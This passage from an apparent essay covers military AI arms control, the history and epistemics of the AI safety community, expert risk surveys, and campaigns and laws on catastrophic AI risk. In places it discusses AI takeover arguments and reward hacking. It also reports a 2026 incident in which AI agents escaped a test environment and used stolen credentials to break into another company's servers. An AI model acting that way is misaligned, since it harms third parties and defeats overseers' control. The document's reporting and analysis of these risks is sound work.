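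Fujimoto and Benz propose limiting and monitoring the computing power that goes into military AI. They suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in AI generally, but nobody has tested this. The link seems more likely to hold for the large models that advise commanders than for drones, since a small chip can be enough to steer a drone into a vehicle. Fujimoto and Benz also suggest, in an argument that resembles Schelling's, that each country might do best to insist that its enemies keep humans in charge of their weapons. A country could do this without trusting those humans, as long as it judged them less dangerous than fully autonomous systems that might pursue military aims without compassion. This argument could become the theory that the field has lacked, because it gives governments a selfish reason to agree.

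The two researchers concede that verification has failed in similar conditions. Members of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention have never agreed on inspections, partly because the same research serves medicine and war and much of it takes place in private companies. Military AI has both problems. But the talks in Geneva have not reached the question of inspections, and better verification tools would not have changed Russia's position on the word "negotiate". The landmine treaty has no inspectors either. For autonomous weapons, the lack of verification matters most to countries that might accept limits if they could trust their rivals to do the same.

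### Why the landmine method has stalled

Belfield judged in 2020 that the prospects of the campaign against autonomous weapons looked similar to those of the landmine and cluster munition campaigns at the same stage. Those campaigns each had a treaty about five years after launch, but this one is in its fourteenth year and does not have one.

Part of the reason is that the campaign had little evidence of harm. The landmine campaign started with hospital records, and the cluster munition campaign could count unexploded bomblets in Lebanese fields. In 2013 autonomous weapons had no known victims of the kind the campaign had in mind. The first widely reported case came in 2021, when UN investigators wrote that a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone might have hunted retreating fighters in Libya the year before without an operator's direction. They did not say whether it had killed anyone. Proof is still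 hard to find because a drone's wreckage rarely shows whether a person chose its target. Activists told ABC News that such drones have attacked by themselves in a few cases but are not yet widely used.

Campaigners reply that waiting for victims defeats the purpose, and that in 1995 the CCW's members banned laser weapons designed to blind people before any army had used them on a large scale. That is a precedent, but armies could easily do without those lasers, and the United States supported the ban.

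Armies have strong reasons to want autonomy. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, and a drone that can finish the attack by itself is still useful after the link fails. Blagden showed that mines had decided none of the 26 conflicts he studied, but a similar study of autonomous weapons would have to follow a war in which both armies are improving them every few months. Landmine campaigners made generals explain why they needed the weapon, a question that drone commanders can answer much more easily. Campaigners against autonomous weapons point out that a pilot can control a drone through a long fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect. They also say that the rules they now propose would leave missile defences and many other systems legal.

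Autonomous weapons changed while diplomats were discussing them. In 2013 most people imagined a robot soldier. By 2026 the pressing cases were cheap drones that take over from their operators for the last few seconds of an attack, and software that proposes targets faster than officers can check them. A treaty written for robot soldiers would have missed both, which is why campaigners prefer a general rule about human control to a list of technologies. But delay also helps the governments that oppose a treaty, because each year more armies own weapons they would have to give up.

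The choice of forum made all of this worse. Canada left the CCW within months of its disappointing result on mines, and Norway left as soon as the CCW refused to negotiate on cluster munitions. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have stayed in it for thirteen years. They had reason to be patient, because the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW, and a treaty that none of them joined would leave out most of the leading developers. Løvold concluded after the November meeting that governments serious about binding rules would have to pursue them outside the CCW.

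### The route through the General Assembly

In December 2023 the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4. It adopted others by 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025. The United States voted for the first resolution but against the one in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states supported another, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

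More countries voted for these resolutions than support a treaty, because the resolutions asked for reports and consultations, which commit a government to nothing. Only about a hundred countries backed binding rules in Geneva, though that would still be enough to open negotiations. In December 2016 the Assembly voted by 113 to 35 to negotiate the nuclear weapons ban, and the conference finished the treaty within seven months. Most of the people needed to repeat that process are in place. Alexander Kmentt, who organised the 2014 Vienna conference on nuclear weapons, also organised one on autonomous weapons there in 2024, and Beatrice Fihn, who led ICAN when it won the Nobel Prize, founded Lex International.

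A treaty made this way would probably begin as the nuclear ban did, without the main owners of the weapon. It could accomplish more than the nuclear ban, because autonomous weapons are cheap and many countries that might sign would be giving up weapons they could otherwise buy within a few years. Countries with a dangerous neighbour would have the same doubts as Finland and Lithuania, and would have to consider that the neighbour might secretly change the software on its drones.

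## How the AI safety community formed, and whether it is an epistemic community

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2015 letter on autonomous weapons, also worried about AI that no army or company could control. It belonged to a community that had been forming since about 2000 around one argument. If engineers built a system that planned better than people do, and its goal differed slightly from what they wanted, the system would have a reason to gather resources and resist its operators, even though nobody gave it that aim. This is because almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and hard to reach once someone has switched the system off.

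Fear of powerful machines is older than the AI safety community. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines might come to dominate people, according to Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*.

### From web forums to AI companies

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, helped found the Singularity Institute to build a machine smarter than people. He came to think that such a machine would be dangerous by default, so the institute turned to making it safe and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In Oxford the philosopher Nick Bostrom was studying existential risks, threats that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field to thinkers like these two. Yudkowsky's essays drew readers to LessWrong,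 a web forum that opened in 2009, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) reached a general audience.

Many of AI safety's recruits and much of its money came from effective altruism, a movement that grew up around Oxford in the 2010s and tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members accept longtermism, the view that people who will live in the far future matter as much as people alive now. On that view, even a small reduction in the risk of extinction can outweigh almost anything else. The movement's career advisers sent students into the field, and its main foundation, Open Philanthropy, paid for research. The FTX Future Fund, financed by Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, added more money in 2022 but collapsed when the exchange went bankrupt that November.

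Two meetings brought in mainstream AI researchers. A conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015 produced a research agenda and an open letter in favour of safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed. Another, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced a set of principles that several thousand people signed. Between the two meetings, researchers from Google, OpenAI and several universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which turned the philosophical worry into engineering questions. One of its five problems is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. By then DeepMind and OpenAI had safety researchers on their own staff.

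Some members have looked to nuclear history for advice. On one of the community's forums, a contributor recommended Adler's study of the missile defence treaty because it described how a group much like the effective altruists had changed what powerful governments did. The study is less encouraging than it may seem, since Adler also listed several reasons for Moscow to sign besides the group's influence.

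### What Ahmed and colleagues found

In 2024 Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues published *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, which argues that these overlapping groups have merged into one epistemic community. An announcement from Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where they worked, describes it as part of a larger effort that also covers the working habits of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The method was qualitative. The researchers examined four places where the community recruits members and produces knowledge:

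- web forums and career advice;
- forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be;
- research papers on AI safety;
- prize competitions.

The study concluded that each of these supports the others. A student might read the forums, take the career advice, join an AI company, and then write papers that the forums discuss. Because members work in companies, universities and policy organisations, it predicted that they would keep influencing the public debate whatever outsiders think of their arguments.

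In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead offered prizes of $15,000 to $1.5 million for work that would inform the fund's basic assumptions about the future of AI. The funder chose the question and helped judge the answers. But it also offered a large reward to anyone who could show that its assumptions were wrong, which few lobbies do. After FTX's bankruptcy, Beckstead wrote that the prizes would probably never be paid and directed entrants to a similar contest at Open Philanthropy.

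Ahmed and colleagues used a looser definition of an epistemic community than Haas's. They required shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge, but did not require members to agree on a policy or governments to recognise their authority. That definition is broad enough to include many religious orders. The study is good evidence that the AI safety community is close-knit, but it doesn't establish whether the community is the kind of group that Haas thought governments listen to.

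Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, took a different view of how united the community is. He thought shared concerns held it together, though its membership was too fluid to define precisely. He also saw its variety as a reason to take it seriously, since its members come from many countries and professions, and some would lose money if governments regulated AI. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accepts that a small group relying on trust and reputation may come to think alike. It proposes a code of conduct under which researchers would publish their materials and document their methods so that outsiders could check them.

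### Belfield's predictions

Belfield had applied the idea of an epistemic community to AI four years earlier, but to everyone who works on or campaigns about AI, including critics of biased algorithms and of military contracts. He used Cross's conditions for expert influence and found all of them favourable. The issue was new and complex, researchers could reach ministers and executives, and the subject was technical enough for data to count. They had also got in early and were more united than their opponents. Belfield worked at a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk, so he was assessing a community he belonged to. His forecasts were cautious, and most have held up:

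| What Belfield expected | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Experts would keep their access to decision makers | Held: officials in several countries took up the community's concerns |
| The subject would become less novel | Wrong: new abilities kept making it new again |
| Technical advances might keep raising new policy problems | Held |
| The subject would become more political | Held |
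| Data would improve | Held for tests of AI systems, but not for the risk of extinction |
| Confidentiality agreements would go on limiting what staff could say | Held |
| Unity might not last | Held |

The first two rows are connected. Belfield feared that experts would have less time to set the terms as the subject became familiar, but rapid AI progress has so far prevented that. On politics, Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models.

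### What seventeen insiders thought had gone wrong

The best evidence on the community's unity comes from *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024). McLean interviewed 17 people in the field between March 2023 and February 2024, asking what human-level AI would look like, how it might cause a catastrophe, how to prevent one, and what mistakes the community had made. He chose people partly for their seniority and diversity of opinion and partly because he could reach them. All of them thought at least to some extent that AI could be an existential risk. None came from MIRI, which several of them criticised. McLean counted only views that people volunteered, so "nine respondents" means at least nine of the seventeen held the view.

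Seven people accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned system takes over, and two rejected it. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at about 1 percent and was more afraid that AI would make inequality extreme and permanent. Alex Turner argued that language models usually understand what people mean, contrary to what older arguments had led people to expect. He thought AI might take over only if somebody told it to.

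They also listed mistakes:

- Nine thought the community relied too much on long abstract arguments that nobody had tested.
- Eight called it insular. It had dismissed people who study present harms such as bias, published on its own forums instead of in journals, and ignored the social sciences.
- Six criticised its public communication.
- Five thought that it had been a mistake to help create the leading AI companies, and three that it was still too close to them.
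- Four said that members deferred too much to a few leaders, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom.
- Three said that it had neglected public opinion and government for too long.

Some of these criticisms contradict each other. Several respondents thought that the public messages were too extreme, while David Krueger thought people were too afraid to say plainly that AI might take over. Adam Gleave said the community "quite possibly has been harmful for the world." Seventeen interviews cannot show how common any of these opinions is, but they show that senior members disagree about basic matters, even though the interviewees were selected for taking the risk seriously.

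### Values

Haas's four elements give a stricter test. Shared values are the easiest to find, since nearly everyone in the community wants to prevent a catastrophe and sees doing so as urgent. They agree less on the reasons, as longtermists care most about the loss of future generations, while others think the danger to people now alive is reason enough.

The community's values also separate it from likely allies. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out in *What Is AI Safety?* that people in the field often talk as if its subject were catastrophes caused by future systems, although a simple definition would cover any research meant to reduce harm from AI, including work on biased hiring software. *Mind the Gap!* analysed more than 6,000 papers and found that safety and ethics researchers work mostly within their own groups, with only fragile links between the two. Campaigners against landmines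 had an easier task in building a coalition, because surgeons, deminers and human rights lawyers all objected to the same injuries.

### Causal beliefs, and what AI researchers say in surveys

The AI safety community's central causal belief is that advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently take control. If AI researchers in general shared this belief, the community could claim to speak for a profession, as ozone scientists eventually could.

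The survey that campaigners cite most often is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues in October 2023 questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Random subsets answered different versions of a question about extinction-level risk. One version asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 people who answered it gave a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The mean is higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Across the versions, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Of the 68 percent who thought good outcomes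 were more likely than bad ones, nearly half still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance.

In a 2022 tournament, described in Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, AI experts argued with superforecasters, who have strong records of predicting world events. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts about an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The panel answered separately for a world where AI remains a capable assistant until 2030 and one where it matches the best people at every kind of task by then. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 AI models the 2023 question.

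| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, no date given | 5% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 2% |
| AI experts, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills over a tenth of humanity, by 2100 | 10% |
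| 59 people invited to a summit for the field's leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| 241 AI models, 2026 | Same as the 2023 survey | 10% |

People who specialise in catastrophic AI risk give much higher estimates of it than AI researchers in general. They may know more about it, or they may have entered the field because they were already worried. The audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a median estimate of around 50 percent before anyone had spoken, which suggests that self-selection explains a good deal of the difference. The AI models' estimates add little evidence, because the models learned from human writing, including the community's own.

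The numbers also depend on how researchers ask for them, which makes them poor measurements of the risk. In a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered with a percentage, and about 750,000 times smaller when they answered in the form "1 in X".

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for probabilities, because doing so casts them as prophets and hides their uncertainty. In the summer of 2024 the team instead asked researchers an open question about what one thing worried them most. Of the 3,718 who answered, only 3 percent named existential risk, and another 4 percent mentioned alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation. When asked to weigh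 AI's benefits against its risks, 87 percent thought the benefits at least matched the risks.

The two results are compatible, since someone can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry more about fake news, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues have shown that existential risk is not the profession's main concern, but not that the profession thinks it negligible. Neither sample is ideal. About 15 percent of the people Grace invited took part, and a group concerned with existential risk ran the survey. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes the AI researcher Thomas Dietterich among the survey's critics. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the answers they analysed came from about 4 percent of those invited.

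Both surveys are also old for such a fast-moving subject. Kauk still used the 2023 figures as the human benchmark in November 2026, although AI systems had by then solved major open problems in mathematics. Newer studies suggest more concern about lesser disasters. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 272 experts who compared their judgements over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if nothing changes. The study counted a financial loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, so these estimates are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

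Leading AI researchers disagree widely about the risk of catastrophe. Yoshua Bengio put the chance at 20 percent in 2023, while Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with him, considers it close to zero. Safety researchers' estimates also vary. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10 percent. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, said about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70 percent within three years if governments neither regulate AI nor slow it down.

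Sceptics can accept that AI will become more capable. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. They argue that people and organisations change slowly, which will limit how quickly more capable AI affects the world. Their disagreement with the AI safety community is about causes, so better evidence could in principle settle it. In the meantime, their view leads them to favour a different policy, strengthening institutions so that society can absorb shocks.

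Even within the community, views on what might cause a catastrophe have been changing. Of the 59 people surveyed before the 2026 summit, 43 wanted to put more effort into preventing people from using AI to seize power. On average, respondents leaned slightly against putting more effort into preventing AI from seizing power by itself, which was the community's original concern.

### Standards of evidence

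The strategists behind the 1972 treaty also had to rely on models, but they agreed on the inputs, such as the number of missiles that would survive an attack, and a sceptic could repeat the calculation. AI safety has no equivalent quantity. Yudkowsky and Bostrom argued mostly from first principles and analogies. Turner told McLean that Bostrom had been wrong to think that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it, would inevitably produce a system that wanted only the reward.

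Hubinger defended the early work by arguing that theory was the best option available when there were no capable general systems to experiment on, though he now thinks experiments are better. Members have moved toward experiments, including tests for dangerous abilities and studies of what happens inside AI models. But they still publish much of this work on their own forums, where ideas travel quickly and outside experts seldom review them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes this as a trade in which the field escaped the burdens of academic life but gave up some of its strengths.

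Events have also begun to provide evidence. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task. This fits the community's old prediction that a system might break rules in pursuit of an ordinary goal. It doesn't settle the larger question, because breaking into a server is still a long way from being able to defeat attempts to stop them.

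### A policy goal

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments halt the race towards systems far more capable than people. It cites a "broad consensus" that misaligned AI is a significant threat, based partly on Grace's survey, in which a minority of respondents (38 percent) saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome. The survey did find broad agreement on a milder claim, that research on reducing AI risks deserves a higher priority.

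The community does not agree on a halt. In McLean's interviews, seven people favoured regulation and two were unenthusiastic. Three wanted to slow AI development, and three said that campaigning for a pause was a mistake, partly because safety researchers would then have to test their ideas on weaker models. Hubinger preferred policies in which companies promise stronger safeguards as their models become more dangerous. Belrose wanted more powerful models released for anyone to use, so that a few companies could not monopolise them. MIRI thinks most of these proposals do far too little.

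The whole community therefore does not meet Haas's definition. Its members share some values and a general fear, but they do not agree on the cause, the rules of evidence or a policy. A subgroup might still meet the definition. MIRI comes close on all four elements, but few governments treat it as the authority on AI. The researchers with the most recognised authority, such as Bengio, have colleagues of equal standing who contradict them. So far, narrower groups have agreed more but had less influence on people who are not already convinced.

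### Working for the firms they would restrain

Belfield thought AI researchers had unusual power over their employers because skilled staff were scarce and could leave. He quoted a survey of British technology workers in which 16 percent of those in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful, compared with 5 percent of technology workers overall. He also warned that confidentiality agreements could silence staff even after they left. Some of McLean's respondents said former staff faced lifelong limits on what they could say. In May 2024 OpenAI dropped terms under which departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company.

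Many of the best-informed people in AI safety work for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, since only those companies have the most advanced models. By contrast, the university chemists who studied ozone did not work for DuPont, and the scientists who testified against missile defence in the 1960s often had university posts to return to. When AI company employees warn about their own industry, they may be more believable because they are speaking against their interests. But warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power, and O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone with a financial or political stake.

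In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that they might have passed material to an outside safety group. A week later OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were over safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no details.

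The three gave a different account, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said he was told he had been fired over how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said he had removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. The three also feared that the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly.

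Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, because the evidence is inside the company. Both could be true if the researchers broke a rule while doing what they thought the work required. OpenAI wrote the rules on what its staff may tell an outside examiner, investigated the alleged breach and decided the penalty. Scientists who depend on an employer in this way can still give good advice, but the public has little way of knowing what they had to leave out.

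### Did the worried speed up the race?

Five of McLean's respondents thought that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had probably made things worse by existing. Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, has said that AI safety largely motivated him. OpenAI's founders gave safety as a main reason for starting the company in 2015, and several of its staff left to found Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI was not careful enough. Daniel Filan compared this to the three biggest oil companies all being founded by people worried about climate change. Belfield thought researchers had power through their ability to leave in protest, but the departures from OpenAI produced a third competitor.

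The charge does not rest only on the founders' motives. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, which funded much of the field's research, gave OpenAI $30 million. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate the arrival of human-level AI, had helped DeepMind find funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have enjoyed the irony of saying this, but he was in a position to know. Safety research also improved AI products. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed a way of training systems on human judgements, partly to make them do what people want, and it later helped turn language models into chatbots that millions of people used.

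The founders defend themselves by arguing that somebody would have built powerful AI anyway, so it is better for careful companies to be among the leaders, where they can study the most advanced systems and set an example. Anthropic has made this argument since its early days. Jamie Bernardi, one of McLean's respondents, added that releasing ChatGPT widely had given the public and governments experience of AI while it was still fairly weak.

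Somebody else would plausibly have built the technology behind GPT if OpenAI had not. Google researchers published the key design behind modern language models in 2017, and the publication Transformer notes that a university laboratory could in theory have made the breakthrough that led to the first GPT model. But OpenAI made it in 2018, and its release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off a commercial rush. Anyone making this defence has to explain why a delay of a few years would not have mattered, since the community itself holds that safety research needs time.

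The claim about carefulness has mixed support. Anthropic initially withheld one of its Mythos models because of its dangerous abilities, which a company indifferent to safety might not have done. OpenAI, also founded in the name of safety, disclosed the escape of its agents and later fired three of the people working on such problems. Nobody can observe a world without these companies, so any estimate of how much time they lost or gained is a guess.

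Among the weapons campaigns, only the nuclear physicists were in a similar position. Many had joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build the bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies knew that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, and Joseph Rotblat, later an organiser of the Pugwash conferences, left the project. Almost everyone else stayed, and some lobbied for international control after finishing the weapon. AI companies still have rivals, so their founders have not faced the decision that Rotblat did.

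## Campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, 2023 to 2026

Until 2023 the AI safety community mostly addressed other AI researchers and their employers, and few of its members approached politicians. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed that, as ministers began to ask about the implications of such systems.

Advocates then took two routes, and some took both. On the inside route, experts advise ministers, run government testing institutes and write official assessments. On the outside route, campaigners publish open letters, hold protests, lobby legislators and spend money on elections.

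### The two statements of 2023

On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments". The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

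No company paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5, and in July Musk announced his own AI company, xAI. Eliezer Yudkowsky did not sign the letter because he thought it asked for too little. He wrote in *Time* that governments should end large-scale training indefinitely and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. The letter had cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, but they objected that the letter focused on hypothetical disasters and ignored harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking other people's data.

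On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google to speak freely, signed it along with Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement did not commit its signatories to any action, so competitors who would never have agreed on a pause could all sign it.

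Companies could ignore the pause letter's demand. The extinction statement made no demand, but politicians could easily repeat it, and in September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out in her annual address to the European Parliament.

### A summit and the institutes it left behind

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an international summit on AI safety. The one-sentence statement can't have been the only reason, because Sunak had met the heads of the three companies six days before it appeared, and his government had already set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced models. He chose Ian Hogarth, an investor, to lead the taskforce. Hogarth had written in the *Financial Times* that April that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI".

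The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in declaring that the most advanced models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration contained no rules, and its useful results were institutional. Britain turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, the United States set up its own, and governments asked Bengio to lead an international scientific assessment. The first full edition, by 96 experts, came out in January 2025. It described where researchers disagreed and recommended no policy, so governments that disagreed about regulation could all accept it.

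At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish the levels of risk at which they would stop developing or releasing a model. They included Google, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Each company sets its own levels, and nobody can punish one that breaks its promise.

The summit in Paris in February 2025 was mostly about investment. The American vice-president, JD Vance, said there that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the final declaration. That month Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and in June the American institute also dropped "safety" from its name. On his first day back in office, Donald Trump had revoked an order by Joe Biden that required companies to report to the government when they trained very large models. Elections can undo work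 done inside government, as American arms controllers had learned when their agency was abolished in 1999.

The campaigns' work lasted better where it had produced a law or a well-funded office. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Bengio helped lead the drafting of the code that explains how. The British institute kept its staff and its access to the companies' models after it changed its name.

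In April 2026, the weapons specialists Shaw, Herzog and Potter brought together more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and nuclear weapons laboratories in Asilomar, California, to discuss how AI might affect nuclear and biological weapons (*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, 2026). They modelled the meeting partly on the Pugwash conferences and took a position between people who talk about extinction and people who worry only about terrorists using chatbots. They later published seven principles, one of which is that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Several leading AI companies have endorsed the process, but many firms and investors do not yet see nuclear and biological restraint as their job. In May, diplomats reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty removed every mention of AI from their draft.

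### The bill that Newsom vetoed

In California, advocates tried to make the companies' promises compulsory. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The final version covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent disasters, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage from an attack on infrastructure.

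OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress. Their best argument was that developers cannot control what strangers do with a model that anyone can download and modify, so the threat of a lawsuit might stop them from publishing such models at all. The bill's supporters included Hinton, Bengio, Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and more than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

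Both houses passed the bill by wide margins. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, arguing that rules based on a model's size would give the public a false sense of security, because a small specialised model might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of academics to advise on a replacement, among them Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill. On 29 September 2025 he signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed.

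| What the largest developers must do | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Protect employees who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents to the state | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, sooner if lives are at risk |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Pay for a yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Take reasonable care to prevent a catastrophe | Yes | No |

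California's SB 53 was the first American law aimed at catastrophic risk from advanced AI models. It requires companies to disclose how they manage that risk but lets them decide how much risk is acceptable. New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul cut it back to be closer to SB 53 before signing it that December. Transformer reported the change with a headline that she "guts" the act.

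In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI as part of a budget bill, which would have blocked the state laws that safety advocates wanted. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, the publication's editor, Shakeel Hashim, said one Monday that the AI safety movement kept "losing every single major policy fight". Less than 24 hours later Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had abandoned a compromise on the ban, and the Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Blackburn's main concerns were children's safety online and musicians whose voices AI can copy. The ban failed because of people worried about present harms and states that wanted to keep their powers, not because of concern about catastrophic risk. In December 2025 Trump tried another way to block state AI laws, ordering the Justice Department to challenge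 them in court.

### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

In September 2025 the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the UN General Assembly. More than 200 prominent people backed it, including former heads of state. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do and what people must never do with it. CIVICUS's *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, an interview with a supporter, gives examples such as controlling nuclear weapons, impersonating people and improving itself without permission. The organisers left the final list to scientists and diplomats.

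The campaign's plan resembled the humanitarian conferences that led to the nuclear ban. A few leading countries would take up the idea, a new UN scientific panel would define the limits precisely enough to verify, and governments would discuss them in 2026 at a summit in India and a UN meeting in Geneva. A UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers would then open treaty negotiations. As of early December 2026, under four weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments had not opened negotiations.

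On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe and strong public support for building it. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, Wozniak, Prince Harry, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. More than 100,000 people signed within weeks. The heads of AI companies who had signed the one-sentence statement in 2023 did not sign this one, since it would have stopped work their companies were doing.

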